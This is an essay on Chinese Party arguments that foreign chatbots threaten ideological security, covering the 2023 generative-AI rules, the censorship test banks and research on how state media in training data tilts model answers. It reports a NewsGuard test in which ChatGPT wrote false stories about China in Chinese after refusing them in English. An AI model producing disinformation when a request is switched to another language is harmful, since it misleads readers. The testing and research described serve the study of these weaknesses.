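# The Chinese Communist Party's case against foreign chatbots as a threat to ideological security

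## Ideological security and the bodies that speak for the Party

Since early 2023, Chinese state newspapers, Communist Party journals, military writers and security officials have argued that foreign chatbots, above all OpenAI's ChatGPT, carry Western values and can be used against the Party's rule. The newspaper China Daily issued such a warning in February 2023. That July, Chinese regulators published the Interim Measures, the country's rules for public services built on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request). Many of the writers describe a threat to "ideological security", a phrase already established in Party doctrine before ChatGPT existed.

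Those who speak for the Party do not all have the same authority. A columnist, a military academic and a minister can use the same phrase, but only the minister can direct a ministry to act on it. How much a reader can learn about Party policy from the argument therefore depends a good deal on who made it and where.

The idea that a chatbot carries values has a technical basis. A developer first trains a language model to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The model picks up patterns in this training data, so a question about a disputed event tends to bring back the account that was most common there. The developer then tunes the model. People write sample answers and rate the model's own attempts, and further training pushes it toward the answers they preferred, including when to refuse.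 The influence of training data is widely accepted in China. *数据投喂泄露隐私,算法生成虚假信息,大模型时代怎么防范安全风险?* (Liu and Li, 2023), a Global Times dispatch from the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, relayed a report in which Chinese and foreign experts warned that bias in training data leads a model to produce biased content. Later adaptation can change a model's answers again. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* points to cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates where local adaptation of Chinese models served to censor human rights content or promote restricted definitions of rights. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to its political answers unless one also knows who tuned it last.

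### A doctrine older than ChatGPT

Ideological security is the Party's term for protecting its official beliefs, and its authority over public values, from rival ideas. Tang Aijun, a professor at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, gave a fuller account in 2022 in *论新时代意识形态安全* ("On ideological security in the new era"). Tang starts from China's National Security Law, which defines national security as a condition in which state power, sovereignty, territorial integrity, the people's welfare and other major interests are relatively free from danger and from internal or external threats, together with the ability to keep them so.

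That definition is very broad when applied to ideas. The threat can come from inside the country as easily as from outside. Because security includes the *ability* to stay secure, officials can act before any harm occurs. A new information channel outside the Party's control is already a gap in that ability, regardless of what it carries.

Tang names four sources of danger: the growing diversity of ideas, the pursuit of profit in the market, infiltration and containment by hostile forces, and new media and technology. The struggle, as Tang describes it, is mostly a competition for people's identification, in which official and unofficial ideologies contend to orient values, hold society together and confer legitimacy. No chatbot is needed for any of this, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. But an American system that answers political questions in fluent Chinese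 fits two of Tang's four headings at once, which may help explain how quickly Party writers found a place for it. The foreign heading is also the one on which Tang is most emphatic elsewhere. In an essay available in English as CSIS's *Ideological Security in the Framework of the Overall National Security Outlook*, Tang accuses Western countries of stepping up the "export" of freedom, democracy and other liberal values in order to overthrow the Party and the socialist system. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese policy texts.)

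Xi Jinping's "holistic" approach to national security, which some translators call the Overall National Security Outlook, gives these worries their importance. Xi proposed it on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Party's Central National Security Commission. It applies the word "security" to a growing list of fields, from defence and finance to food, the deep sea, data and AI. CSIS's *Ideological Security as National Security* contrasts this with the United States, where new technologies have also strained older, narrower ideas of national security but have not led to any concerted political discussion of how the concept should change.

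China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, set out the order of the fields on Xi's list in *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, a 2024 article for the Party journal Qiushi. He called political security the "lifeline" of national security and put it before everything else. It comprises the security of state power, of the political system and of ideology. Ideology therefore belongs to the top tier of the doctrine, next to the survival of the regime. An official who can show that a product endangers ideological security has a much stronger case against it than one who can show only that it is inaccurate or bad for local companies.

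The doctrine does not, however, require officials to shut out foreign technology. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), applied it to networks in a book published in July 2023, the month of the Interim Measures. *General Secretary Xi Jinping's Introduction to Important Ideology Regarding China* (2023) repeats the same trio of state power, system and ideology from the 2022 Party Congress report. It also rejects the belief that closing the door makes a country safer, and treats failure to develop as the greatest insecurity. The passage concerns the defence of networks and data, so reading it as a welcome for ChatGPT would go too far. Still, the doctrine could support both officials who wanted to keep foreign models out and those who wanted to learn from them.

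Cognitive warfare is a narrower idea than ideological security. It means efforts to weaken an opponent by changing what its people believe and how they judge, so it requires an attacker. On Tang's account, commercial media and a variety of opinions can endanger ideological security even without one.

### The department and the regulator

The Central Propaganda Department, officially called the Publicity Department in English, has formal charge of these matters and directs ideology, media and publishing for the Party. Its head is Li Shulei, a Politburo member, as Xinhua's *Symposium held to study Xi's works on culture* (2026) confirmed in October. Li still held the post on 11 November, when he lectured the department's staff on the decisions of a recent Party plenum.

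Much of the department's power lies in instructing others. According to *China's External Propaganda Activities* (2023), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the American Congress, the department issues guidance on specific messages for audiences abroad, and state media, ministries and Party bodies carry it out. Since 2018 the department has also supervised the large broadcaster that Xi's government formed by merging three state television and radio networks. Its guidance rarely becomes public, so readers of an article usually have to guess whether there was an instruction behind it and what that instruction was.

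The CAC is close to the department but not part of it. It has one name as a public-facing government regulator and another within the Party as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a body that the leadership upgraded from a "leading group" in March 2018. The CAC leads on the rules for generative AI, including filing, the registration and security review that a service must pass before it launches to the public.

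The clearest tie between the two bodies is Zhuang Rongwen, who was already a deputy head of the Publicity Department when he became head of the commission's office in the summer of 2018, according to Beijing Review's *New Cyberspace Affairs Head* (2018). He held both positions more than eight years later, when Qiushi's issue of 1 December 2026 introduced him as deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department and director of the CAC under both its names. Since the head of the AI regulator is also one of the propaganda department's leaders, the two bodies probably share an idea of what counts as harmful content. This does not mean that the department drafted the AI rules, or that every CAC decision about a chatbot is a propaganda decision.

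### The outlets, and how much each one proves

Seven publications recur in the argument about foreign AI. The table lists them from most to least authoritative. The placements at the top and bottom are fairly secure, but the order in the middle is a judgement, because a specialist publication can have great authority in its own field and little outside it.

| Outlet | Body behind it | Weight as evidence of Party policy |
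|---|---|---|
| People's Daily | The Party's Central Committee | The flagship newspaper; strongest in editorials and in columns under house pen names |
| Qiushi | The Central Committee | The main theory journal; strongest when the author is a leader or minister |
| PLA Daily | The Central Military Commission | High on military thinking, limited on civilian regulation |
| Study Times | The Central Party School | A forum for Party theorists and officials |
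| China Cyberspace | The CAC | A good guide to the regulator's concerns, within a narrow field |
| China Daily | A state-owned company | An English-language paper with a largely foreign readership |
| Global Times | People's Daily | Hawkish and popular; the least authoritative of the seven |

Bureaucratic rank gives some idea of how Party outlets differ in standing. In 2026, People's Daily named the journalist Du Shangze a deputy editor in chief, a post with vice-ministerial rank, according to Caixin's *China Promotes First 1980s-Born Official to Vice-Ministerial Rank in State Media* (2026). Global Times belongs to the same newspaper group, but CSIS cautions that the tabloid, though directly owned by the Party, does not have its parent's standing.

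The kind of text matters at least as much as who publishes it. A regulation binds companies, and an agency can punish those that ignore it. A minister's article in Qiushi binds nobody directly, but it commits the head of a ministry to a position, and subordinates will read it for direction. An article by Chen, who by 2026 had taken up cognitive warfare, therefore counts for more than a dozen essays by military academics. Government white papers fall in between. They are tools of public communication that signal priorities, as *Sources of instability* (von Sydow, 2025) explains in its commentary on China's national security white paper of that year.

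A signed commentary is much weaker evidence. It shows that an author held a view and that an editor considered it safe to print. The author may be passing on official guidance, or may be a scholar with a personal theory who wants to be noticed. The reliably nationalist Global Times has also published a Tongji University scholar who saw potential for deeper cooperation between China and the European Union. That article alone does not show a change in China's policy toward Europe.

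Commentaries on AI disagree in the same way. In Study Times, a Party School newspaper, Li Chunyan urged propaganda officials to use technology such as ChatGPT to "guide international discourse", as reported in South China Morning Post's *Beijing must harness AI to boost China's image on the 'global stage'*. Li's article also called for stricter content checks to make up for "value defects" in what AI generates, so it presents the foreign chatbot as both a hazard and a model to learn from. The Party may want its officials both to fear ChatGPT and to copy it, but one article cannot establish that. Several outlets making the same point within a few weeks would be better evidence, though the writers may only have been reading one another.

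### What the department's leaders have published

Neither the Central Propaganda Department nor its head, Li Shulei, is known to have argued in a public text that foreign chatbots threaten ideological security. Xinhua's account of Li's November lecture focuses on Party discipline and does not mention AI.

The nearest thing to a case against foreign chatbots is Zhuang's December 2026 article in Qiushi, *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (roughly, "Better serving the nation and benefiting the people through governance of the online ecosystem"). Zhuang (2026) does not raise the subject, although he has every reason to. He quotes Xi's warning that a Party unable to get past the hurdle of the internet will not get past the hurdle of long-term rule. He also describes cyberspace as a major channel for differing ideas and values, and adds large models and AI agents to what regulators must now govern.

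Yet the AI dangers that Zhuang goes on to name are deepfakes, false information, poisoned data, criminal use of agents, information bubbles, compulsive use and biased algorithms. Where he turns to problems that cross China's borders, his example is online fraud, and his remedy is international cooperation. "Cognitive warfare" appears once, beside "public opinion warfare", in a passage about promoting China's image abroad, and he does not connect it with AI. He names no foreign chatbot. Generative AI figures in the article largely as a domestic industry under supervision, with more than 1,300 services through the filing process and over five billion registered users. (China has about 1.1 billion internet users, so the second figure must count many people several times.)

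This could mean either that the department's leadership never cared much about ChatGPT or that by late 2026, with approved Chinese services everywhere, Zhuang saw no need to warn readers about foreign ones.

The *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), or Global AI Governance Initiative, is more authoritative and comes closer to the argument, though it comes from the government's diplomacy and not from the propaganda system. In it, China opposed using a lead in AI technology to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs and social systems. China also called on those who supply AI to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. The passage names no country or product, so taken literally it would restrain a Chinese company selling models in Malaysia as much as an American one whose chatbot reaches users in China.

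Outside readers therefore piece together the framing of foreign chatbots as an ideological threat from newspapers, Party School scholars, military writers and officials who work around the department. The lack of a statement from the department itself proves little, because it does much of its work through instructions to editors. The published material is consistent with a campaign run through such instructions, but also with editors and academics guessing, without any instruction, what their superiors would like to read.

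## The 2023 warning about ChatGPT and the rules that kept the market domestic

On 20 February 2023, China Daily warned about ChatGPT on Twitter and the Chinese social media platform Weibo. It wrote on Weibo that the chatbot "could provide a helping hand to the US government" in spreading disinformation and manipulating global narratives, according to ANI, an Indian news agency. The tweet promoted a video from Media Unlocked, a series that the reporters Meng Zhe and Xu-Pan Yiru have hosted since 2019. Meng, Xu-Pan and Ge (2024), in *How CNN smears Chinese journalists by labeling them as AI fiction (I)*, describe the series as explaining facts about China, often to counter biased Western narratives. The warning is weak evidence of Party policy because it came from two reporters whose regular work is answering foreign coverage, and half of it went out on Twitter, which China blocks.

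The video's main example is a question about Xinjiang, a region in north-west China that is home to the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. ChatGPT answered by citing reports of mass internment, forced labour and other persecution. Xu-Pan called this "perfectly in line with US talking points", according to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site. An expert said that a few articles are enough to influence what ChatGPT produces on a specific question. Meng concluded that Washington could use the chatbot for its own geopolitical ends.

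The conclusion goes well beyond the exhibit. Journalists, researchers and human rights groups have written a great deal about Xinjiang, and a model trained on that writing would give much the same answer without any American official having touched it. The expert's mechanism is plausible for obscure subjects, where a handful of texts may be all that a model has seen, but Xinjiang is not an obscure subject. And if a few articles really are enough, Chinese state media, which publish heavily in English, could exploit the same weakness. The video does show something narrower: anyone in China who could reach ChatGPT could get an account of Xinjiang that no Chinese editor would print. (Whether ChatGPT leans towards Western values in general is a separate question, which scholars have tried to measure.)

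On 12 April 2023, China Daily published a video that cited ChatGPT to support its claim that the United States runs a secret biological laboratory in Kazakhstan. Asked in Chinese who had set up the laboratory with Kazakhstan, ChatGPT had replied that the US Department of Defense funds it. *Beijing Deploys ChatGPT to Advance 'Biolabs' Disinformation Narrative* (Wang, 2023), an article for the ratings company NewsGuard, found no evidence for the claim. The Kazakh foreign ministry had said in 2020 that the country fully owns the laboratory and now pays for it alone, though American money had helped earlier. Wang believed that Chinese state media had never before cited a chatbot as an authority on the news. Two weeks later, *ChatGPT-3.5 Generates More Disinformation in Chinese than in English* (Wang, 2023) reported on a test with seven false stories about China. ChatGPT generally refused to write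 them up in English but did so in Chinese, which fits poorly with the view that it reliably repeats Washington's positions.

### The order to Tencent and Ant

On 22 February, two days after the warning, the Japanese business publication Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, directly or through third parties. (Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, and Ant is the financial affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba.) Technology companies would also have to report to regulators before launching similar services of their own. According to The Business Post's *Don't offer ChatGPT services* (2023), which carried the story the same day, the reason given was official alarm at ChatGPT's uncensored replies.

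Nikkei relied on unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. Some later accounts, such as one in Georgetown Security Studies Review, date the order to 22 February, but that is the day the story appeared. Regulators may well have spoken to the companies before China Daily posted its video, so the timing does not show that the video prompted the order.

ChatGPT was not officially available in China when the order came, but people reached it through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, and outside developers had put dozens of "mini programs" on WeChat that claimed to offer it. Tencent suspended several of these, including copycats. One executive told Nikkei that the company would have stayed away from ChatGPT even without a ban, because some users would inevitably ask politically sensitive questions and "the platform would be held accountable for the results".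 The Chinese state usually controls the internet this way, by making companies liable for what appears on their services, which leads them to remove more than they are told to.

### From the April draft to the Interim Measures

The CAC, China's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, when Chinese companies were already rushing into the field. That same day Alibaba announced that it would build its new chatbot into all its services, while state media cautioned investors about a "valuation bubble" (Gordon, 2023, *Beijing state media warns against 'excessive hype' around A.I*).

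Under the draft, AI output had to reflect the Party's twelve core socialist values and could not contain material that subverts state power. Providers and users would be responsible for what the systems generated, and services would need a security assessment. China Media Project quoted Zhang Xiaogang, a computer engineer in Australia, who called this "making AI first join the Party" and expected it to hold back innovation. Huang Chuxin of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had argued for the idea behind the draft in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, writing in a People's Daily magazine that the Party should move from controlling the media to controlling data.

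The CAC and six other government bodies issued the final version, the Interim Measures, in July 2023, and it took effect on 15 August. It was much softer than the draft. Providers would have had to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, but the final text requires them only to take effective measures to improve its quality. The final version also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content, and exempted research and development that does not reach the public. It kept the political core, including the duty to uphold core socialist values, which Zhang (2025), a study of how Chinese chatbots handle sensitive topics, also counts among the main demands of the 2023 rules.

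Six articles of the Interim Measures matter most for foreign models:

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 2 | The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China; internal use and research fall outside them |
| 4 | Output must uphold core socialist values and must not incite subversion or harm the national image |
| 7 | Providers must use training data and foundation models from lawful sources |
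| 9 | The provider carries the legal responsibility of a producer of online content |
| 17 | A service able to shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and must file its algorithm |
| 20 | If a service supplied from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the CAC has other bodies take technical or other measures against it |

Article 20, which was not in the April draft, covers services from abroad. It allows the authorities to act against a foreign service that does not comply with Chinese requirements, and it does not mention Western values or any country. Under its wording, a foreign chatbot that met every requirement could stay. In practice, the article wrote into the rules for generative AI a power to block foreign sites that the authorities had used for more than a decade.

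### What a foreign model would have had to pass

The Measures are brief, and reviewers needed criteria to test against. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, provided them in TC260-003, a technical document on basic security requirements for generative AI services.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wanted to launch a public chatbot that spring, built on Llama, a model whose trained weights (its internal numbers) the American company Meta lets others download. The rules would not have covered a tool for the company's own staff, but a public chatbot had to be filed. The application would have run into trouble almost at once, because under TC260-003, providers building on another company's foundation model were supposed to use one that had itself been filed, and Meta had not filed Llama. The company could perhaps have argued that heavy retraining had made the model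 its own.

The Hangzhou company would then have had to account for the training data. Under the document, the provider should have people check at least 4,000 items drawn at random from the data, and at least 96 per cent of them should be free of 31 listed risks. The provider should also combine foreign sources with domestic ones. Meta has not published all the text used to train Llama, so the company could have vouched only for the data it had added itself.

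The tests of the chatbot's answers were easier to pass, since retraining and filters can change what a foreign model produces. The chatbot had to give acceptable answers to 90 per cent of at least 1,000 test questions. The company also needed one bank of questions that the chatbot should refuse and another that it should answer. The chatbot had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first bank and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second bank had to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes, among other subjects, so the company could not simply silence the chatbot on politics and had to make it give approved answers. The application could go to the provincial cyberspace office, and then to the CAC, only after the chatbot met these requirements.

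Connecting the service to a model on OpenAI's servers would have been even harder, because the company could not have inspected or retrained that model in the same way, and OpenAI's terms did not allow its use from China.

Since 1 November 2025, the reference has been the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which also covers training data, the model and the provider's safeguards. The "T" marks it as recommended, not compulsory, but a company that needs the CAC's approval has a strong reason to follow it. Because the standard has its own wording, the 2024 clause on filed foundation models may not reflect what reviewers ask for in 2026.

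### Did the warning keep ChatGPT out?

OpenAI had never made ChatGPT available in China when China Daily warned about it. The company did not accept Chinese or Hong Kong phone numbers for registration, according to Time, and told Reuters that "conditions in certain countries make it difficult or impossible" to operate. China had blocked Google, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter by 2010, and Reddit and Wikipedia by 2019, so it would very probably have blocked ChatGPT too.

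Censors had also taken down a Chinese chatbot more than a week before China Daily's warning. Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* (2023) recounts that ChatYuan, launched by a Hangzhou company on 3 February 2023, lasted six days. Its removal suggests that foreign origin was not the main worry.

Industrial policy also supported domestic chatbots. In mid-February the Beijing city government promised in a white paper to help leading companies build a model "benchmarked against ChatGPT", according to Tech Wire Asia (2023), and city agencies were opening up public data to support the work. Irene Zhang (2023) wrote in *China's ChatGPT Fever* that by 21 February every major Chinese technology company was working on a chatbot. All of these companies stood to gain from ChatGPT's absence.

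American companies later tightened their own restrictions on China. Chinese developers had been able to build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface, even though the ChatGPT app was unavailable to them. OpenAI ended this access in July 2024 without giving a specific reason, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate. Determined users can still get around these restrictions. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group, probably in China, that used VPNs to reach ChatGPT and had it write posts in the voices of Americans opposed to new data centres. In this case, the propaganda went in the opposite direction from the one China Daily had warned about. OpenAI thought the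 group probably belonged to a private company working for provincial-level government in China.

All this counts heavily against the warning as a cause, but much less against ideology. The "conditions" that OpenAI mentioned presumably included censorship, and one Chinese executive told Nikkei that the industry had understood from the beginning that ChatGPT could never enter China for that reason. Protecting local industry also does not explain the earlier blocks very well, since Wikipedia sells nothing, although Baidu, the Chinese search company, runs a rival encyclopaedia. The Party's control of information was probably enough to exclude an uncensored chatbot, even without the claim that Washington might be steering it.

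Foreign technology was welcome as long as it did not give the Chinese public uncensored answers. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) notes that Chinese developers used Meta's open model for the People's Liberation Army, in breach of terms that Meta could not enforce. Officials would be unlikely to tolerate a foreign model in the army if they thought its values were impossible to remove. Foreign companies can apparently serve Chinese users too, if they censor their products. In May 2025 the exiled dissident known as Teacher Li shared one user's report that Microsoft's Copilot would not discuss how to bring down Xi Jinping but answered the same question about Donald Trump. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) treats this as a sign that Western services operating in China face the same restrictions as Chinese ones.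 The report describes only one user's test, but it is consistent with the rules.

The political scientist Jinghan Zeng sees two fears at work. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that ChatGPT's success made China anxious about losing the technological race and also about its ideology and the security of the regime. China responded by regulating generative AI to protect stability at home while building up its own capabilities. Zeng places this within the "security dilemma", in which one state's efforts to make itself safer alarm a rival, which then responds in kind. Here the alarm crossed the Pacific twice, since the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek later unsettled the United States. (In November 2024 a DeepSeek model scored 52.5 per cent on a test of advanced mathematics on which OpenAI's o1-preview had managed 44.6.)

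Zeng argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that Beijing presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. On that reading, a warning about a foreign chatbot can also encourage people to build a Chinese one.

An account with two motives is hard to refute, because controls count as evidence for one and subsidies for the other. Cases where the two fears called for different policies are a better test. With ChatYuan, the government put control first, and China lost a home-grown chatbot while it was racing to catch up. When it softened the rules between April and July 2023, it put catching up first. Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise describes China as giving priority to economic stimulus after ChatGPT appeared and gaining confidence only with DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025. Each fear seems to have had some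 independent effect on policy, so Zeng's account holds up better than one based on ideology or protectionism alone.

### What China built instead

A large domestic market grew behind these barriers. Shanghai alone had 169 filed models by July 2026, according to *2026世界人工智能大会释放AI发展新信号* (乔, 2026), a report on the city's AI conference. Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, had more than 382 million monthly users, according to *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026). Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* puts the number of generative AI users in China above 600 million and treats it as a national achievement.

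The state news agency Xinhua has gone further, with a system whose purpose is openly ideological. On 5 June 2026 Reuters (2026) reported, from filings with the Shanghai Stock Exchange, that Xinhuanet planned to spend over 1.1 billion yuan on an AI agent called Xinhua Yudian, or "Xinhua lexicon". Xinhua controls 51 per cent of the shares in Xinhuanet, a listed company, according to a 2025 acquisition report on the company. The filings described the agent as a tool for "learning, researching, and disseminating" Xi Jinping Thought. Officials drafting documents could use it to check that they had quoted Xi correctly, which is valuable because a misquotation can damage a career. Xinhuanet promised to build the agent on Xinhua's "pure and clean" library of texts.

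Xinhua launched the agent on 26 June, three weeks after the Reuters story. According to Xinhua (2026), it can teach theory, trace sources, recommend news, verify information and draft articles, and the agency plans to keep training it with users' help. In the agency's Korean-language report, *신화통신, AI 시사정보 에이전트 '신화어전' 공식 출시* (2026), Xinhua's president, Fu Hua, calls the project a first step, and much of the money may therefore still be unspent. According to the South China Morning Post, Xi had already urged Politburo members in 2019 to use AI in gathering, producing and distributing news, and to "harness algorithms with [the party's] mainstream values".

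The "pure and clean" library largely follows the same reasoning as China Daily's complaint. If articles shape a chatbot's answers, a news agency can supply the right ones. But a capable language model needs far more text than any agency's archive holds. Xinhua mentions "cutting-edge large-model technologies" alongside its own data, and the likeliest design is a general model, trained on a much wider range of writing, that looks up Xinhua's texts or has had further training on them.

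Most Chinese users encounter the rules through ordinary commercial chatbots. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), includes tests of chatbots on Xinjiang, the subject Xu-Pan had raised with ChatGPT. Alibaba's Qwen dismissed reports of concentration camps there as "baseless speculation" and used the government's term, vocational training centres. Baidu's Ernie called investigations into the camps "rumours" made up by forces hostile to China.

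## The argument that ChatGPT carries Western values, and the evidence for it

China Daily's reporters concluded from a single answer about Xinjiang that ChatGPT could serve Washington. Scholars in China's schools of Marxism, the university departments that teach the Party's ideology, have since built a theory around the same complaint. Their theory, which is much better than the reporters' video, describes how training data comes to influence what readers think, and parts of it can be tested.

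### From the training data to the reader

*Mechanism, Logic and Governance of Ideological Risk*, a Chinese journal article on ChatGPT, argues that the risk comes from the data, that algorithms make it worse, and that it spreads beyond the model. Most of the text ChatGPT was trained on is in English, so its account of Chinese politics starts from foreign journalism and scholarship. *The Bias and Regulation in the Dissemination of Generative Artificial Intelligence* adds that a model trained on human writing copies the prejudices in that writing and reinforces them as its answers circulate.

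The argument also concerns developers' choices. *A Reshaped World?*, an article by scholars at Huaqiao University that CSIS has translated, discusses "discursive power", roughly the power to set the terms in which other people discuss a subject. It argues that with a chatbot, this power belongs to whoever can set the algorithm and so influence what the chatbot takes in and which answers it favors. *The Ideological Risks of ChatGPT and Its Countermeasures*, by Liu and Zhao (2024) of the school of Marxism at Tianjin Normal University, warns of technological monopoly and of algorithms that outsiders cannot inspect.

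Li, Huang and Gu (2024), of the military's National University of Defense Technology, argue that values can slip in through ChatGPT without readers noticing. Their paper, *Research on the Issues of Infiltration of Values in Natural Language Processing*, lists four ways this can happen: through the data people feed it, its shows of weakness, its self-optimisation and the "linguistic landscape" around it. By shows of weakness they presumably mean the apologies and admissions of ignorance that make a chatbot seem harmless. They argue that the values then harden, partly through a kind of unspoken instruction.

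The last step of the argument concerns the user, and writers at the schools of Marxism usually have students in mind. In *Application, Challenges and Strategies of ChatGPT in Ideological and Political Education*, Du and Hu (2024) fear that students who rely on the chatbot will lose the habit of critical thinking. They also write that the United States and other Western countries "may" use it for ideological penetration of Chinese campuses.

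If the tilt comes from foreign data and developers, using Chinese ones should correct it. Du and Hu therefore want AI products with Chinese intellectual property and a Chinese "discourse system", meaning the vocabulary and categories in which the Party describes the country. Liu and Zhao call for domestic core technology and strict rules for algorithms. They also want to break open "information cocoons" so that citizens see a wider range of information, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the programme. Both articles appeared in little-cited provincial journals, with impact factors below 0.5.

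A 2023 test by researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology gives some support to the first step of the argument. ChatGPT told them that Yao Ming, the retired basketball star, was the first Chinese woman to play professionally in the United States, and it mixed up two classic Chinese novels, according to *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, a New York Times report by Pierson and Wang. The researchers also concluded that the chatbot produced "biased commentary about China" and would not sidestep political questions, according to a summary of the report in Christian Daily International's *China's propaganda is already shaping what AI tells the world*. The mistake about Yao probably reflects a lack of training text about him in any language, and it does not serve American interests.

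### Fairclough's method applied to ChatGPT

*Research on the Construction of ChatGPT's Discourse Concerning China* (Chen and Sun, 2026) is the most developed attempt to show from ChatGPT's own replies that it carries Western values. It appeared in the year's first issue of South China Normal University's social science journal. Chen and Sun gave ChatGPT representative keywords connected with "socialism with Chinese characteristics", the Party's name for its system, and analysed the replies with corpus software, which finds patterns in large bodies of text.

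Chen and Sun use the framework of the British linguist Norman Fairclough, who examines language at three levels. At the first level, the words and storylines of the text itself, they found negative narratives about authoritarianism, human rights, and threat and conflict. The second level, discursive practice, covers how a text is put together and how it affects readers. They found that ChatGPT mixes indirect speech with claims that have no marked source, so that nobody is answerable for what it says. It also gives points for and against and then sums up, a pattern they call Hegelian, which they say makes the answer more persuasive and hides the position behind it. The third level is the society that produced the text, where they point to Western-dominated data sets and to American and Western political and capitalist ideology. They conclude that ChatGPT has become an "agent" of that ideology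 under the cover of intelligent technology.

The second finding is the most interesting but also the weakest. An even-handed answer can still reflect a choice about which considerations matter, such as weighing China's economic growth against its human rights record, and many readers will not notice that choice. But if criticism of China is treated as bias and balance as concealed bias, it is hard to think of any answer, except perhaps one that repeated the Party's position, that would have counted against the thesis.

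The abstract does not state how many replies Chen and Sun collected, in which language they wrote their prompts, which version of ChatGPT they used or whether they gave the same keywords to any other model. The prompt language alone can change the results a great deal. A comparison model matters even more, because without one a reader cannot tell how much of what Chen and Sun found is peculiar to ChatGPT. Transcripts are also not enough to support the third level, because they cannot show that American capital or politics caused the chatbot's replies.

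*A Reshaped World?* deals less with ChatGPT's actual answers. Its examples of biased output are user reports that the chatbot played down the contributions of Black women and belittled certain political figures. These are complaints about prejudice in general, but the article uses them to support the much larger claim that a country with a monopoly over international network data can deliberately pollute training data and so shape users' views.

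By 2026 the language was stronger. Li Siyu, of the Liaoning provincial Party School, wrote in the magazine Digital Economy that technological hegemony was producing a new "digital colonisation". (*Mechanism, Logic and Governance* uses the same phrase, but blames the logic of capital.) Li says that some AI systems lean systematically towards the West, and cites a Brookings Institution commentary on ChatGPT's political bias and a study by researchers at two American universities and Xi'an Jiaotong University. Both works, however, are about bias between left and right, not between China and the West. Li's remaining evidence is that models evade or play down the facts about historical ownership when people ask in English.

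### The tilt changes with the language

The American sociologist Hannah Waight has said that people tend to assume, wrongly, that AI learns neutrally from whatever is online. The Chinese authors share this view. *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*, Zuckerman's article in the magazine Prospect, quotes her on research that confirms their mechanism but finds it working in the Party's favour.

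In an early NewsGuard test, in April 2023, Wang asked ChatGPT-3.5 to write up seven false stories about China. It refused six of them in English but wrote all seven in Chinese, in both the simplified script of the mainland and the traditional script of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Asked for an article reporting that Uighurs in Xinjiang had never been detained, ChatGPT declined in English, but in simplified Chinese it denied large-scale detention and described government programmes of education and training, close to the official line. The test was small, and it measured whether the model would comply with requests for false stories, not what it would say unprompted. OpenAI may simply have trained its refusals less thoroughly in Chinese.

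Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a set of six studies in the journal Nature. They first searched the Chinese portion of CulturaX, a public training set drawn from the web, for long overlaps with newspaper articles that the Central Propaganda Department had scripted and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying Xi Jinping Thought. More than 3.1 million documents matched, which was 1.64 per cent of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, up to nearly 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most of the official phrasing had reached the data through copies elsewhere on the internet.

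OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the team tested whether the companies' models had memorised distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. Given the first ten words, commercial models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary Chinese web text. The phrases were therefore very probably in the training data.

The next study was an experiment in which the team further trained copies of Llama 2, a version of Meta's open model whose training had included little Chinese text, on scripted news, other state-controlled news about the same subjects or a random sample of Chinese web pages. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets had a similar but weaker effect.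 Asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country with a "people's democracy".

In that example, the unmodified American model, answering in Chinese, gave just the kind of reply the Marxism schools complain about. The remedy they propose would work, at least technically, since training on a modest amount of official prose was enough to reverse the answer.

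ChatGPT, however, was trained on far more Chinese text than Llama 2. The team put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, and nine assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time, but split about evenly on questions unrelated to China. When another model judged the answers, the gap was bigger for larger systems, at 84 per cent for GPT-4o against 72.6 for GPT-3.5, and 88.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus against 68.8 for the smaller Claude Sonnet. Waight and colleagues have since replicated the result on newer models. They also found the pattern beyond China, across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language. The less free a country's press was, the more favourably models answered about its government in that language compared with English.

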